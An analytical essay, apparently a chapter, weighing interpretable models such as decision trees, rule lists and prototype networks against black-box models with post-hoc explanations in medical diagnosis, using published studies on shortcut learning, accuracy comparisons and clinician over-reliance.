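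Grad-CAM can distinguish between classes when the objects are in different places. In Selvaraju and colleagues' photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" covers the cat and the map for "dog" covers the dog. When they showed people maps for pictures with two kinds of object, the people identified the right kind in 61% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation. But a scan with a single mass is more like the photograph of the husky, because the evidence for a malignant growth and the evidence for a benign one lie in the same spot. Two maps that both highlight the mass would not help a surgeon choose between the diagnoses.

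Another experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues shows how little a Grad-CAM map can reveal about the network's classification. They altered the cat and dog photograph too slightly for people to notice, but the network then assigned a probability of more than 99.99% to "airliner". Its probability for "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, yet the map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues count this as a strength, since the method found the dog even though the network misclassified the image. For a doctor it is a warning, because a map for "cancer" could mark a plausible region even when the network gave cancer a probability near zero.

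Finer maps give a better hint of which features a network used. For a picture of a tiger cat, Guided Grad-CAM highlights the stripes, which suggests that the network used them to identify the type of cat. However, this detail comes from guided backpropagation, which Adebayo and colleagues found could produce similar detail for a network with random weights.

In *Med-CAM*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2026) try to find the smallest part of a medical image that preserves the network's verdict. For each image, they train a small second network to draw a sharp mask. The training penalises large masks and rewards those that keep the classifier's diagnosis the same and its internal responses similar when everything outside the mask is hidden. The mask resembles the shortened paths of Izza and colleagues, which contain only the answers needed to guarantee a tree's verdict, but there is no proof that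 the network's verdict would stay the same against every possible background.

Suhail and colleagues report that masking raised the classifier's average confidence from 75% to 93% on images of skin lesions. They take this as a sign that the masks contain the decisive evidence, but it also means that the classifier did not respond to the masked image as it did to the original. The mask may have removed evidence against the diagnosis, and its sharp outline may have added a shape that the original lacked. In any case, the doctor still sees only a region. A question in a decision tree, such as whether the duct is wider than 5 mm, names the property that counts, whereas a radiologist with a heat map has to guess it. (Some image networks are built to show more than a location, at a possible cost in accuracy.)

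### Finding shortcuts

Sometimes a person only needs to know the location. If the bright patch lies over a printed letter in the corner of an X-ray, how the network used the letter hardly matters, because no use of it could be medically sound.

Selvaraju and colleagues found such a shortcut in a network they had trained to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search. The network did well on other pictures from the search but got only 82% right on a separate test. Grad-CAM maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. They then found that 78% of the doctors in the training pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of pictures the same, and the retrained network got 90% right on a more balanced test.

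Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, found that a network could tell which hospital a chest X-ray came from. Pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at another, so this helped the network predict the disease without examining the lungs. Heat maps highlighted the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image. Rudin's example of the word "portable" also comes from this study. Portable machines are typically used for patients too ill to go to the X-ray department, so the type of scanner is a clue to how sick the patient is.

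DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found something similar in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*. Their networks appeared to detect COVID-19 very accurately but did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. Saliency maps often highlighted text and markers outside the lungs.

These cases count against a strong reading of premise 3, since post-hoc explanations revealed real and important errors. But a heat map can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut is in a particular part of the image. Asare warns that nearly all the tumour-free images in his collection came from one source. A network could learn to recognise the overall contrast or graininess of that source's scans, which is everywhere in the image, so no bright patch could reveal it. Testing on scans from other sources can reveal this kind of shortcut. The six networks were almost equally accurate on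 the original collection, at 94.5% to 95.6%, but their accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 95.0% on a separate dataset.

### One patient compared with many

Heat maps are more useful for auditing a network than for deciding whether to operate on one patient. Suppose, using invented figures, that a network relies on a shortcut for 20% of the patients it flags, and that the map reveals this in half of those cases and never gives a false alarm. An auditor who looks at the maps of 50 flagged patients will see about five suspicious ones, and the chance of seeing none is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A surgeon has just one map. If it looks normal, the probability that the network used a shortcut for this patient falls only from 20% to 0.10/0.90, or about 11%.

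Before any patient loses an organ, an auditor can also follow up a suspicion as Selvaraju and colleagues did, by collecting new images, retraining the network and testing it again. In *PulmoX-Net*, a study of a chest X-ray network, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps for images that the network had classified correctly and found that nine visibly highlighted artefacts. Accuracy figures alone would not have revealed this. However, the clinicians were judging whether the maps looked plausible, so the network could still have relied on shortcuts in some of the other 91 images if those shortcuts happened to lie near the disease.

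For the surgeon, an odd map is more informative than a normal one. A bright patch over a marker is a good reason to order another test before operating. The surgeon learns less from a patch over the tumour, because it would be expected both from a sound network and from one that had learned to use, for example, a biopsy clip beside the tumour. One of the researchers behind the study by Saporta and colleagues is similarly cautious, describing saliency maps in Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* as "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

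Covering the suspicious area and running the network again would show the surgeon more reliably than the map whether that area affected the prediction. If the predicted probability of cancer falls from 0.9 to 0.2 when a technician blacks out a letter in the corner, the letter affected the prediction. The result is harder to interpret when the technician covers part of the pancreas. A black square inside an organ is as unnatural as some of LIME's artificial patients, so the network's output may be just as arbitrary.

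## Whether an interpretable model costs accuracy

Premise 4 is that a small tree loses little or no accuracy compared with a black box. Rudin makes the more cautious claim that accuracy and interpretability do not "necessarily" trade off, so a trade-off in some applications would not refute her. Her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, where she finds that, after preprocessing, logistic regression and decision lists often do as well as deep networks and tree ensembles. She could therefore be right even if premise 4 is false, because a hospital might find an accurate regression formula but no accurate tree.

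Rudin also objects to the usual way of measuring the trade-off, which is to run several algorithms on one fixed dataset. In real projects, analysts study the results, find mistakes in the data, correct them and train again. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance much more, and the most accurate models were sparse ones with meaningful features. This is a good reason to use interpretable models during development but a weaker reason to use one for the final decision, because a hospital could use a tree to help clean its data and then train a black box on the cleaned data.

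Complicated models can also lose accuracy through typing errors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. If each factor has a 1% chance of being entered wrong, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake. With ten factors, fewer than 10% would. Small models lose this advantage if a hospital's software fills in the values automatically.

### Why an accurate simple model may exist

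Rudin reports that a list of three rules predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. A theoretical argument suggests that such ties should be common. It concerns the Rashomon set, which contains all models of a given class whose error lies within a small margin of the best one. (In Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, four characters give different accounts of the same crime.) Let F be the class of models, $\hat L(f)$ the share of training cases that model f misclassifies, and $\hat f$ the model in F with the fewest errors. The Rashomon set is then

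$$\hat R(F,\theta)=\{f\in F:\ \hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}$$

where θ is the margin. If the best model misclassifies 15% of patients with pancreatic cysts and θ is 2 percentage points, the set contains every model in F that misclassifies 17% or fewer.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon ratio as the share of all models in F that belong to the Rashomon set. They argue that if the ratio is large, the set probably contains a simple model. Suppose F has 100,000 models, and a random sample of 500 of them are the simple ones. If the ratio is 1%, the chance that none of the 500 is in the Rashomon set is about 0.7%. A hospital could then search only the simple models and expect to find one nearly as good as the best model in F. If the ratio is 0.01%, the chance of finding none rises to 95%.

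Nobody chooses simple models at random, and Semenova and colleagues call this example artificial, but they think it may still approximate how some simple classes lie within complex ones. They also give a second argument for the same conclusion. It assumes that every complex model has a simple one close to it, and that small changes in a model's predictions change its measured error only slightly. Neither argument applies if all the simple models are far from the accurate complex ones. For example, a tree with five questions about single pixels cannot approximate a network that can recognise a tumour anywhere in a scan.

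The guarantee also depends on the models' errors across all future patients, which nobody can measure. Those errors have to be estimated from training data, and the estimate is poor if there are few patients. With 500 patients and 95% confidence, the theorem's allowance for sampling error is about 5.5 percentage points, which could hide a serious loss of accuracy. A simple model may still exist when the ratio is small. Knowing that a model is in the set may not be enough for a surgeon, because two models that each misclassify 17% of patients can miss very different numbers of cancers.

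A hospital can roughly estimate its chances of finding a simple, accurate model before it searches for one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* recommends running many different kinds of algorithm on the data. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set (the set of models with close to the best accuracy) is probably large, and the search is more likely to succeed.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why the Rashomon ratio, the share of models in a class that are good, is often large in fields such as healthcare. When a complex model fits the noise in the data and then does badly on new cases, analysts tend to switch to a simpler class, where the ratio is larger. Many medical outcomes are noisy because a patient's survival depends on many factors that the data don't record. A tree and a neural network may therefore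 be equally accurate only because neither can predict the outcome well.

### Results on medical tables

*Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten standard methods on two tabular medical datasets. In the first, the task is to predict depression from blood measurements in UK Biobank, a large health study. In the second, it is to make a yes-or-no prediction about hospital patients from a private critical-care database. In both tests, patients were split evenly between the two classes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the accuracy of seven of the methods after training on 1,000 or 3,000 patients.

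| Model | Depression, 1,000 | Depression, 3,000 | Critical care, 1,000 | Critical care, 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 54.2% | 59.1% | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| Optimal rule list (CORELS) | 60.2% | 59.8% | 71.2% | 71.3% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 63.0% | 65.2% | 76.5% | 73.9% |
| Boosted tree ensemble (XGBoost) | 63.3% | 67.1% | 76.9% | 75.2% |
| Boosted tree ensemble (LightGBM) | 63.4% | 68.8% | 76.2% | 74.9% |
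| Simple neural network | 59.4% | 63.3% | 75.7% | 72.0% |
| Transformer network for tables | 60.8% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 74.4% |

The single tree was 9 to 10 percentage points behind the better boosted ensemble in every column, and the rule list was 3 to 9 points behind. These large losses count against premise 4.

The explainable boosting machine did much better. It gives each measurement a curve that shows how much each value adds to or subtracts from the risk, then sums these contributions. It can also include some pairs of measurements. Boosting builds the curves from trees, but a reader can inspect the curves without looking at the trees. With 1,000 training patients, it came within half a point of the best ensemble on both tasks, as Rudin would expect. With 3,000, it was 3.6 points behind on depression and 1.3 points behind on critical care. It is also harder to follow than a small tree,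 since many measurements produce many curves.

Differences of a point or two in this table mean little, because each test used 1,000 patients, which gives an accuracy of 70% a standard error of about 1.4 points. In a second experiment on depression, also with 1,000 training patients, the single tree scored 56.2%, compared with 54.2% in the first. The gap between the single tree and the ensembles is too large and too consistent to be due to chance. But the comparison did not include an optimal decision tree, such as GOSDT produces, which might have narrowed the gap.

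Xu and colleagues did not test a scoring system either. The closest model they tested was logistic regression, which was right 61.9% of the time on depression with 1,000 training patients and 63.3% with 3,000. It was at least as accurate as the simple neural network. A scoring system, with fewer features and whole-number weights, would probably have done somewhat worse. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, argue strongly for interpretable models but concede that scores and rules simple enough to calculate by hand may lack accuracy on complex datasets.

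The ten methods also leave out tabular foundation models. TabPFN, a well-known example, is a network trained in advance on a very large number of artificial tables so that it can classify the cases in a new table without separate training. It is a black box, and if it did better than the boosted ensembles on these tasks, choosing a tree would lose more accuracy than the table suggests. Its use may be limited for genetic data, where Avelar, Ou-Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Biologically Informed Deep Neural Networks for Multi-Omic Integration, Pathway Activity Inference*, expect its memory requirements to cause problems.

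### Rules written by a language model

Xu and colleagues mainly set out to test a new way of producing readable rules. A program first summarises how each measurement differs between the classes in the training data. A language model then uses medical knowledge to suggest cut-offs and writes a short program made up of if-then rules or points to add up. Xu and colleagues run this short program on patients, give the language model a report of the errors and ask for a small revision. After several rounds, they keep the version that did best on a separate group of patients. The language model plays no part in classifying new patients, so anyone who can read the final program can follow the whole computation.

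With 3,000 training patients, these rules were 56.1% accurate on depression, below the single tree and almost 13 points below LightGBM. On critical care they were 70.5% accurate, better than the single tree but slightly worse than CORELS. Xu and colleagues describe the rules' performance as comparable to state-of-the-art methods, but the depression results do not support this.

The rules score higher on F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged patients who are sick. On depression they scored 0.621, against 0.594 for the single tree. A high F1 score can still come with many false positives. When half of the patients are sick, a program that flags everyone scores 0.667. The rules flagged 60% of the healthy patients, who would all be treated needlessly if each flag led to an irreversible treatment.

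The method is most useful when there are very few patients to train on. After training on ten critical-care patients, the rules were right 64.1% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the explainable boosting machine. The language model's medical knowledge presumably made up for the missing data, which could be useful for rare diseases. With 50 patients, the explainable boosting machine was more accurate, at 70.3% compared with 68.0%.

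Xu and colleagues also found that the rules handled rare classes in the training data better than the standard models did. Many of the standard models put almost every patient in the common class. However, they kept the cut-off for these models at a probability of 0.5. A hospital would set the cut-off at its treatment threshold, which might remove much of the difference.

The choice of language model affected the kind of errors the rules made. Of the seven versions that Xu and colleagues tried on depression, the one using GPT-5.5 had the highest F1 score and the lowest accuracy. Its rules caught 89.9% of the patients with depression but correctly classified only 19.2% of the healthy ones. Each rule also has a comment giving a medical reason for it. A doctor can rely on the code as a record of the computation, but the reason is only a language model's opinion, and the automatic checks do not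 establish whether it is correct.

### A tree built on pathway scores

When there are thousands of raw measurements, a small tree needs a summary of them. Avelar and colleagues tried this for breast cancer, which a widely used scheme divides into five molecular subtypes. They summarized the data as scores for biochemical pathways, which are groups of genes that take part in the same process.

For each pathway, a small neural network receives only the activity of that pathway's genes and turns it into one score. A second network tries to reconstruct the activity of all the genes from the scores, and training reduces the reconstruction error. If $x_p$ stands for the measurements of the genes in pathway p, E for the first kind of network and D for the second, the program calculates

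$$a_p=E_p(x_p),\qquad \hat x=D(a)$$

and adjusts both kinds of network until $\hat x$ is as close as possible to the original data x. The subtypes play no part in this stage. Avelar and colleagues then chose the most informative pathway for each subtype and trained a decision tree on those five scores. They allowed it only five leaves, one for each subtype.

The tree was less accurate than the full models. Avelar and colleagues show the loss in charts but give no number for it in the text. They conclude that accurate prediction requires a larger set of interacting pathways. However, they aimed to demonstrate an extremely simple model, not to find the most accurate tree. A tree with ten or fifteen leaves might have recovered some of the lost accuracy and still been readable, so the result doesn't show how much accuracy a reasonably small tree must lose.

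People may also be unable to follow this tree. A question such as "is the sphingolipid metabolism score above 0.4?" is hard to interpret because, as Avelar and colleagues warn, the scores have no fixed direction. A high score could mean high gene activity in one pathway and low activity in another. Some scores are also nonlinear, so a score twice as high need not mean twice the activity. When they averaged scores from repeated training runs, they first had to reverse the signs of some to make the runs agree. A doctor who had learned that a high score indicated one subtype could therefore find that it indicated another after the hospital retrained the network.

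Unlike in an ordinary network, only the genes in a pathway can affect its score, so a biologist can rule out every other gene as an influence on the tree's question about that score. But nobody can measure a pathway score independently, as a radiologist can measure a duct, so people can interpret the tree only as well as they can interpret its scores.

### Image networks that people can partly follow

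Trees over raw pixels fail because a tumour can appear at different positions in an image. If a patient lies one centimetre further to the left in the scanner, the answers to most questions about single pixels may change, even though the patient's body is the same. Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved accuracy on images, but she thinks developers can build some forms of interpretability into a network without losing that accuracy.

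Grote distinguishes strong from moderate interpretability by design. The strong version uses a simple kind of model, such as a tree or a regression formula. The moderate version usually combines a deep network with parts that people can follow. Grote thinks only the moderate version is realistic where deep networks perform extremely well, as in much of medical imaging.

BagNet is an example of the moderate version. It scores small patches of an image separately and combines the scores linearly. Grote reports that it came close to the best networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Its developers can map exactly how much each patch contributed to the total. Grad-CAM's usual heat map does not provide this, because it leaves out the evidence against a class. But each patch's score still comes from a deep network, so BagNet's map shows how much a patch counted but not why.

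Grote's main medical example is a network that Barnett and colleagues presented in 2021 for judging whether masses in mammograms are malignant. Radiologists marked the edges of the masses in some of the training images, and the network learned typical examples of these edges, called prototypes. The training penalised it for using irrelevant parts of the image. The network highlights the regions of a new mammogram that resemble a prototype and estimates the probability of cancer from the resemblance. A radiologist can compare the highlighted regions with the prototypes and disagree that they are alike.

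Barnett and colleagues compared the network with radiologists by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen malignant case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. The radiologists reached 0.91 and the network about 0.84. Measuring any accuracy lost to interpretability would instead require comparing the network with an unconstrained one trained on the same images, and Grote considers it unclear how that comparison would turn out.

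More recent proposals keep the same basic idea. Bektaş and Gönen recommend prototypes for medical use, along with concept bottleneck models, which are networks that first estimate features people recognise and then base the prediction on those features. For a pancreatic scan, such a network could answer the questions in the small cyst tree described earlier. But the tree cannot use anything in the scan that the chosen features leave out.

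Grote objects that the line between built-in and post-hoc explanations is blurry. He asks whether placing an attention map, which highlights regions of the image, in the last layers of a network rather than on top of it affects how faithful the map is. It does if the network must use the highlighted regions to produce its output, because the map then describes a real step of the computation. Grad-CAM's map, by contrast, has no effect on the output. However, a prototype network may judge two regions similar for reasons a radiologist would not accept, such as their brightness, and the displayed comparison would not reveal this.

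A small loss of accuracy on a test collection may also disappear in practice. Grote cites a review of medical imaging that found that the apparent lead of the best models on one benchmark was partly noise. Asare's brain-scan networks differed far more on outside data than on their original images. Grote would rather have a model whose behaviour doctors know and which stays stable across hospitals than one that performs very well under some conditions and fails badly under others. But an interpretable model, such as a prototype network, could also fail on images from a new scanner, so hospitals have to test both interpretable and black-box networks on outside data before they can tell which he would prefer.

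### How much accuracy a check is worth

A tree can be the better choice even if premise 4 is not strictly true. In the earlier example, where half of the flagged patients were sick, a check before surgery was worth 1.05 units per flagged patient, or 1,050 units per 1,000 flagged patients. At 9 units per missed case, that offsets at most about 117 additional missed cases.

This is a generous allowance. If the black box finds 90% of the sick patients, nobody checks its flags, and both models flag 500 healthy people, then by this estimate a tree would break even if it found about 69% of the sick patients. But the estimate should count only the benefit that readability adds to the surgeons' usual checks. In the earlier variant, where that added benefit was worth 0.30 units per flagged patient, it would offset only about 33 missed cases, and the tree would have to find about 84% of the sick patients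 to break even.

A check also becomes less valuable as more of the flags are right, because there are fewer false positives to catch and more true positives to reject by mistake. To show how much this matters, the next table applies the sensitivities and specificities that Xu and colleagues measured in critical care, after training on 3,000 patients, to 2,000 new patients, half of them sick. Nobody checks LightGBM's flags. As in the example, treating a sick patient gains 9 units, an unnecessary operation loses 6, and the check removes half of the false positives and a tenth of the true positives.

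| Model | Sick patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Value without check | Value with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 515 | 200 | 3,435 | 3,572 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 617 | 138 | 4,725 | 4,584 |
| LightGBM | 599 | 101 | 4,785 | – |

The single tree starts 1,350 units behind LightGBM, and the check recovers only about 137 of them. Even if doctors rejected all 200 false positives and no correct flags, the tree would gain only 1,200 units and still trail LightGBM. The explainable boosting machine starts 60 units behind. With these assumptions the check makes it worse, because 82% of its flags are correct and doctors wrongly reject a tenth of those. If they rejected only 5% of the correct flags, the check would add about 136 units and put this model ahead of LightGBM.

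## Whether people catch more errors with an interpretable model

Premise 5 is that people who can follow a model's computation catch errors they would otherwise miss. Developers could audit the whole model before anyone uses it, looking for rules that would harm some patients. Clinicians could check a single output at the bedside and reject it. Grote treats these as separate purposes. The evidence that interpretable models help is much stronger for audits than for bedside checks.

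### The pneumonia models

The best-known audit took place in the mid-1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project at several institutions to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset their AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. On another dataset they led by only about 0.02.

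The project also tried a program that learned readable rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but it produced the rule mentioned earlier, that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have denied them the care that lowered their risk.

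The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same asthma pattern from the same data. They knew several ways to fix it, such as removing asthma from the features, but they withheld the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received more aggressive treatment, and a network could have learned that pregnancy was protective. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had learned the asthma pattern too, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight.

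The project thus did not adopt the rules that exposed the problem, which fits the earlier point that a hospital could use a tree during development and a black box for patients. But a tree can expose only the patterns it has learned itself. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more detailed readable model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. The model adds up curves, like the explainable boosting machine in the earlier comparison. Its AUROC was 0.857, against 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. It showed the asthma pattern again and also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. These patients, too, may have received earlier or more aggressive care. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 talk, Caruana says he believes the old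 networks had also learned the chest pain pattern, and that nobody knew because the rules did not cover it.

This supports the decision to withhold the networks, but it also counts somewhat against small trees. A short list of rules is easy to audit partly because it leaves out most of what the data contain, and here a model with 56 terms revealed more. A readable model also doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a fault. If the logistic regression formula gave chest pain a negative weight, as seems likely, anyone who read the formula could have seen the error.

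The curves also showed that no patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, apparently because the hospitals had entered every rate in that range as 0. A small tree can hide this kind of problem, as in the earlier example where "no lump" could mean that nobody had looked for one.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the asthma problem. The asthmatic patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so a model that predicted low risk for them was usually right. In his slides for a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana calls the unrepaired model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

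Still, the case doesn't show that people would have missed the error without a readable model. The pneumonia data had only 46 features. An auditor could have run the network on each patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and done the same for every other yes-or-no feature. This would probably have revealed the asthma pattern, though patterns involving two features would have taken longer to find, since 46 features form 1,035 pairs.

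### An experiment with apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested how 3,800 lay people check a model's predictions, much as a clinician would at the bedside. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments, most with help from a regression formula that used two or eight features. Some saw the formula's weights (the clear model), and others saw only its predicted price (the black box). The two-feature and eight-feature formulas gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

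The formula added $350,000 to the predicted price for every bathroom. The researchers could see from this weight that it would overprice an apartment with many bathrooms and little else, so they made up an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants with the clear model could see the same weight, and the experiments tested whether they would correct the model's price.

| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Correction of the overpriced apartment |
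|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Worse with the clear model |
| 2 | 750 | Prices at typical American levels | Worse with the clear model |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People no longer guessed the model's prediction first | Worse with the clear model |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual mix of rooms | No clear difference |

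In the first two experiments, people with the clear two-feature model were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they did understand it. But they followed it no more closely on ordinary apartments, where following it would have made their estimates more accurate. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people with a clear model stayed closer to the inflated price than people with a black box. The result was similar for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, where people with a clear model made worse estimates than people with a black box, and people with no model did best.

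Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think information overload is the likely cause. Someone focused on the model's weights may not notice that the apartment is odd. The result of experiment 4 fits this explanation, because the warning removed the clear model's disadvantage.

In these experiments, people understood the clear two-feature model better but were worse at correcting its errors. This is strong evidence against assuming that people who understand a model will catch its errors. However, the models were weighted sums, not trees, and the researchers say that results could differ with trees, experts or medical tasks.

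### Clinicians with biased predictions

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized study of 457 American hospital clinicians. The clinicians reviewed descriptions and X-rays of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw two cases without a model, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps meant to explain the predictions.

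| | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

The heat-map explanations recovered about 2.3 points of the loss from the biased models, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heat maps could have reversed more than half of the loss or made it slightly worse.

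The heat maps often gave the clinicians a fair chance to see the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its maps highlighted bones, where an X-ray shows signs of age, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians accepted the model's diagnosis even though the maps showed that it relied on the wrong part of the image, so the failure was not mainly one of faithfulness, the subject of premise 3.

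A tree with the same fault would have a split on whether the patient was 80 or older, which is easier for clinicians to interpret than a bright collarbone. But age does affect the risk of pneumonia, so some clinicians might find the split reasonable and accept the prediction.

Other studies of heat maps have had mixed results. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with a model and saliency maps than with the model alone. They also became better at telling the model's correct outputs from its wrong ones, which is the ability premise 5 is about. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's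 prediction and 88.5% with a saliency map added, but the last gain was not significant. Only eight of the studies in the review, or 15.7%, had a low risk of bias.

### The missing comparison

A limited search found no experiment comparing clinicians who used a small tree with clinicians who used an equally accurate black box with explanations. One may exist, but if not, the central claim of premise 5 is untested.

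*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) comes close to testing premise 5. Its classifier is a decision tree with 80% accuracy, but its users see only SHAP values, counterfactuals and the results of changing a feature themselves. The study compares presenting these explanations on a dashboard with presenting them through a conversational assistant. If another group had seen the tree itself, the study would have tested the premise with identical predictions in every group.

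Many clinician studies measure agreement instead of error detection. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes one in which physicians agreed with a sepsis model in 87% of cases, and LIME listed at least two of the features they had considered important in 69%. High agreement is good if the model is right, but it doesn't show what the physicians would do when the model is wrong. The survey also covers a study of 112 clinicians and developers, in which the developers stressed the model's interpretability, while the clinicians wanted its output to be clinically plausible. This fits their different tasks, since developers audit how the model works in general and clinicians check whether its output makes sense for a particular patient.

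A fair test would give both groups the same outputs, make some of them wrong, and count rejected errors and rejected correct outputs separately. It could also secretly replace some of the model's explanations with shuffled ones, as *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did in ten cases. If clinicians do just as well with shuffled explanations, they are not using the information the explanations give about the patient.

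### Over-reliance

Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means accepting a machine's output when other evidence should have led the person to reject it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an example in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

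The more recent *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a decision aid suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one. They tended to feel more confident with the aid, whether or not its suggestion was correct.

A tree could reduce over-reliance by making outputs easier to verify. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an algorithm more when its output is harder to check independently. With a tree, a surgeon can use an on-screen ruler to check whether the duct is wider than 5 mm, whereas no measurement can confirm that a bright patch means cancer. This is probably the best argument for premise 5 at the bedside, although checking the measurements will not catch a wrong diagnosis caused by an error in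 the tree's rule.

That confirmation could even increase over-reliance. The same review notes that explanations sometimes make people trust wrong recommendations more, and a tree path of two or three sensible questions may be just as reassuring. In the first apartment experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the clear two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, but this difference did not appear in experiment 2.

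Trees may also overload readers less than formulas with many weights, because a doctor reads only one short path. In the first two apartment experiments, the clear model with eight features gave the worst results on several measures. But the clear model in experiment 4 had only two features, and people still corrected its errors less often than those of the black box. A small tree may similarly lead people to miss errors by drawing their attention to the features it uses and away from everything else. A vet concentrating on the size of two swellings could forget to ask whether the herd has had the BCG vaccine.

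Clinicians can also trust a simple system too little. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes early prescription software that used simple, fixed rules and thresholds to warn of dangerous drug combinations. Doctors overrode many of the warnings, including some that mattered, because so many were of little relevance.

The most promising remedies in the apartment experiments can be used without a readable model. A program can warn that a case is unusual, and a doctor can record a diagnosis before seeing the model's. The warning in experiment 4 helped people using the black box as well as those using the clear model. If hospitals adopted both remedies, doctors would have fewer errors left to catch with a tree's help.

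### What the experiments imply for the value of a check

In the formula for the value of a check, d is the share of false positives that doctors reject and a is the share of true positives that they reject by mistake. Most of the experiments above do not report these figures, but *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 study of examinations for Barrett's oesophagus, allows a rough estimate. Examiners disregarded a correct suggestion and made a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. If this is a share of all 1,034 decisions, as the study's other percentages are, they wrongly rejected about 19% of the correct suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, they still reached the right diagnosis about 36% of the time.

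Suppose that a surgeon's d and a were 0.36 and 0.19, and that half of the flagged patients were sick. With the earlier values of 9 units for a correct operation and 6 for the harm of an unnecessary one, the check would be worth about 0.2 units per flagged patient. If the harm were only 1, it would lose about 0.7 units. (The endoscopy figures combine positive and negative suggestions, so they are only a stand-in for d and a.)

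These figures are for doctors checking an ordinary AI suggestion, and a tree has to improve on them. In the earlier variant where the tree added 0.1 to d, it would have to raise the share of errors doctors catch from 36% to about 46%, without making them reject more correct flags. None of the experiments shows a readable model doing this.

The results of Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the improvement could be small. Heat maps raised accuracy by 2.3 points with the biased models and 1.5 points with the standard ones. Accuracy over three diagnoses differs from a rejection rate, but if the explanations raised d by 0.023 and lowered a by 0.015, they would be worth about 0.14 units per flagged patient. A tree with the same effect could miss about 15 more sick patients per 1,000 flagged before it became the worse choice, compared with 117 more under the earlier assumption that a check catches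 half of all false positives.

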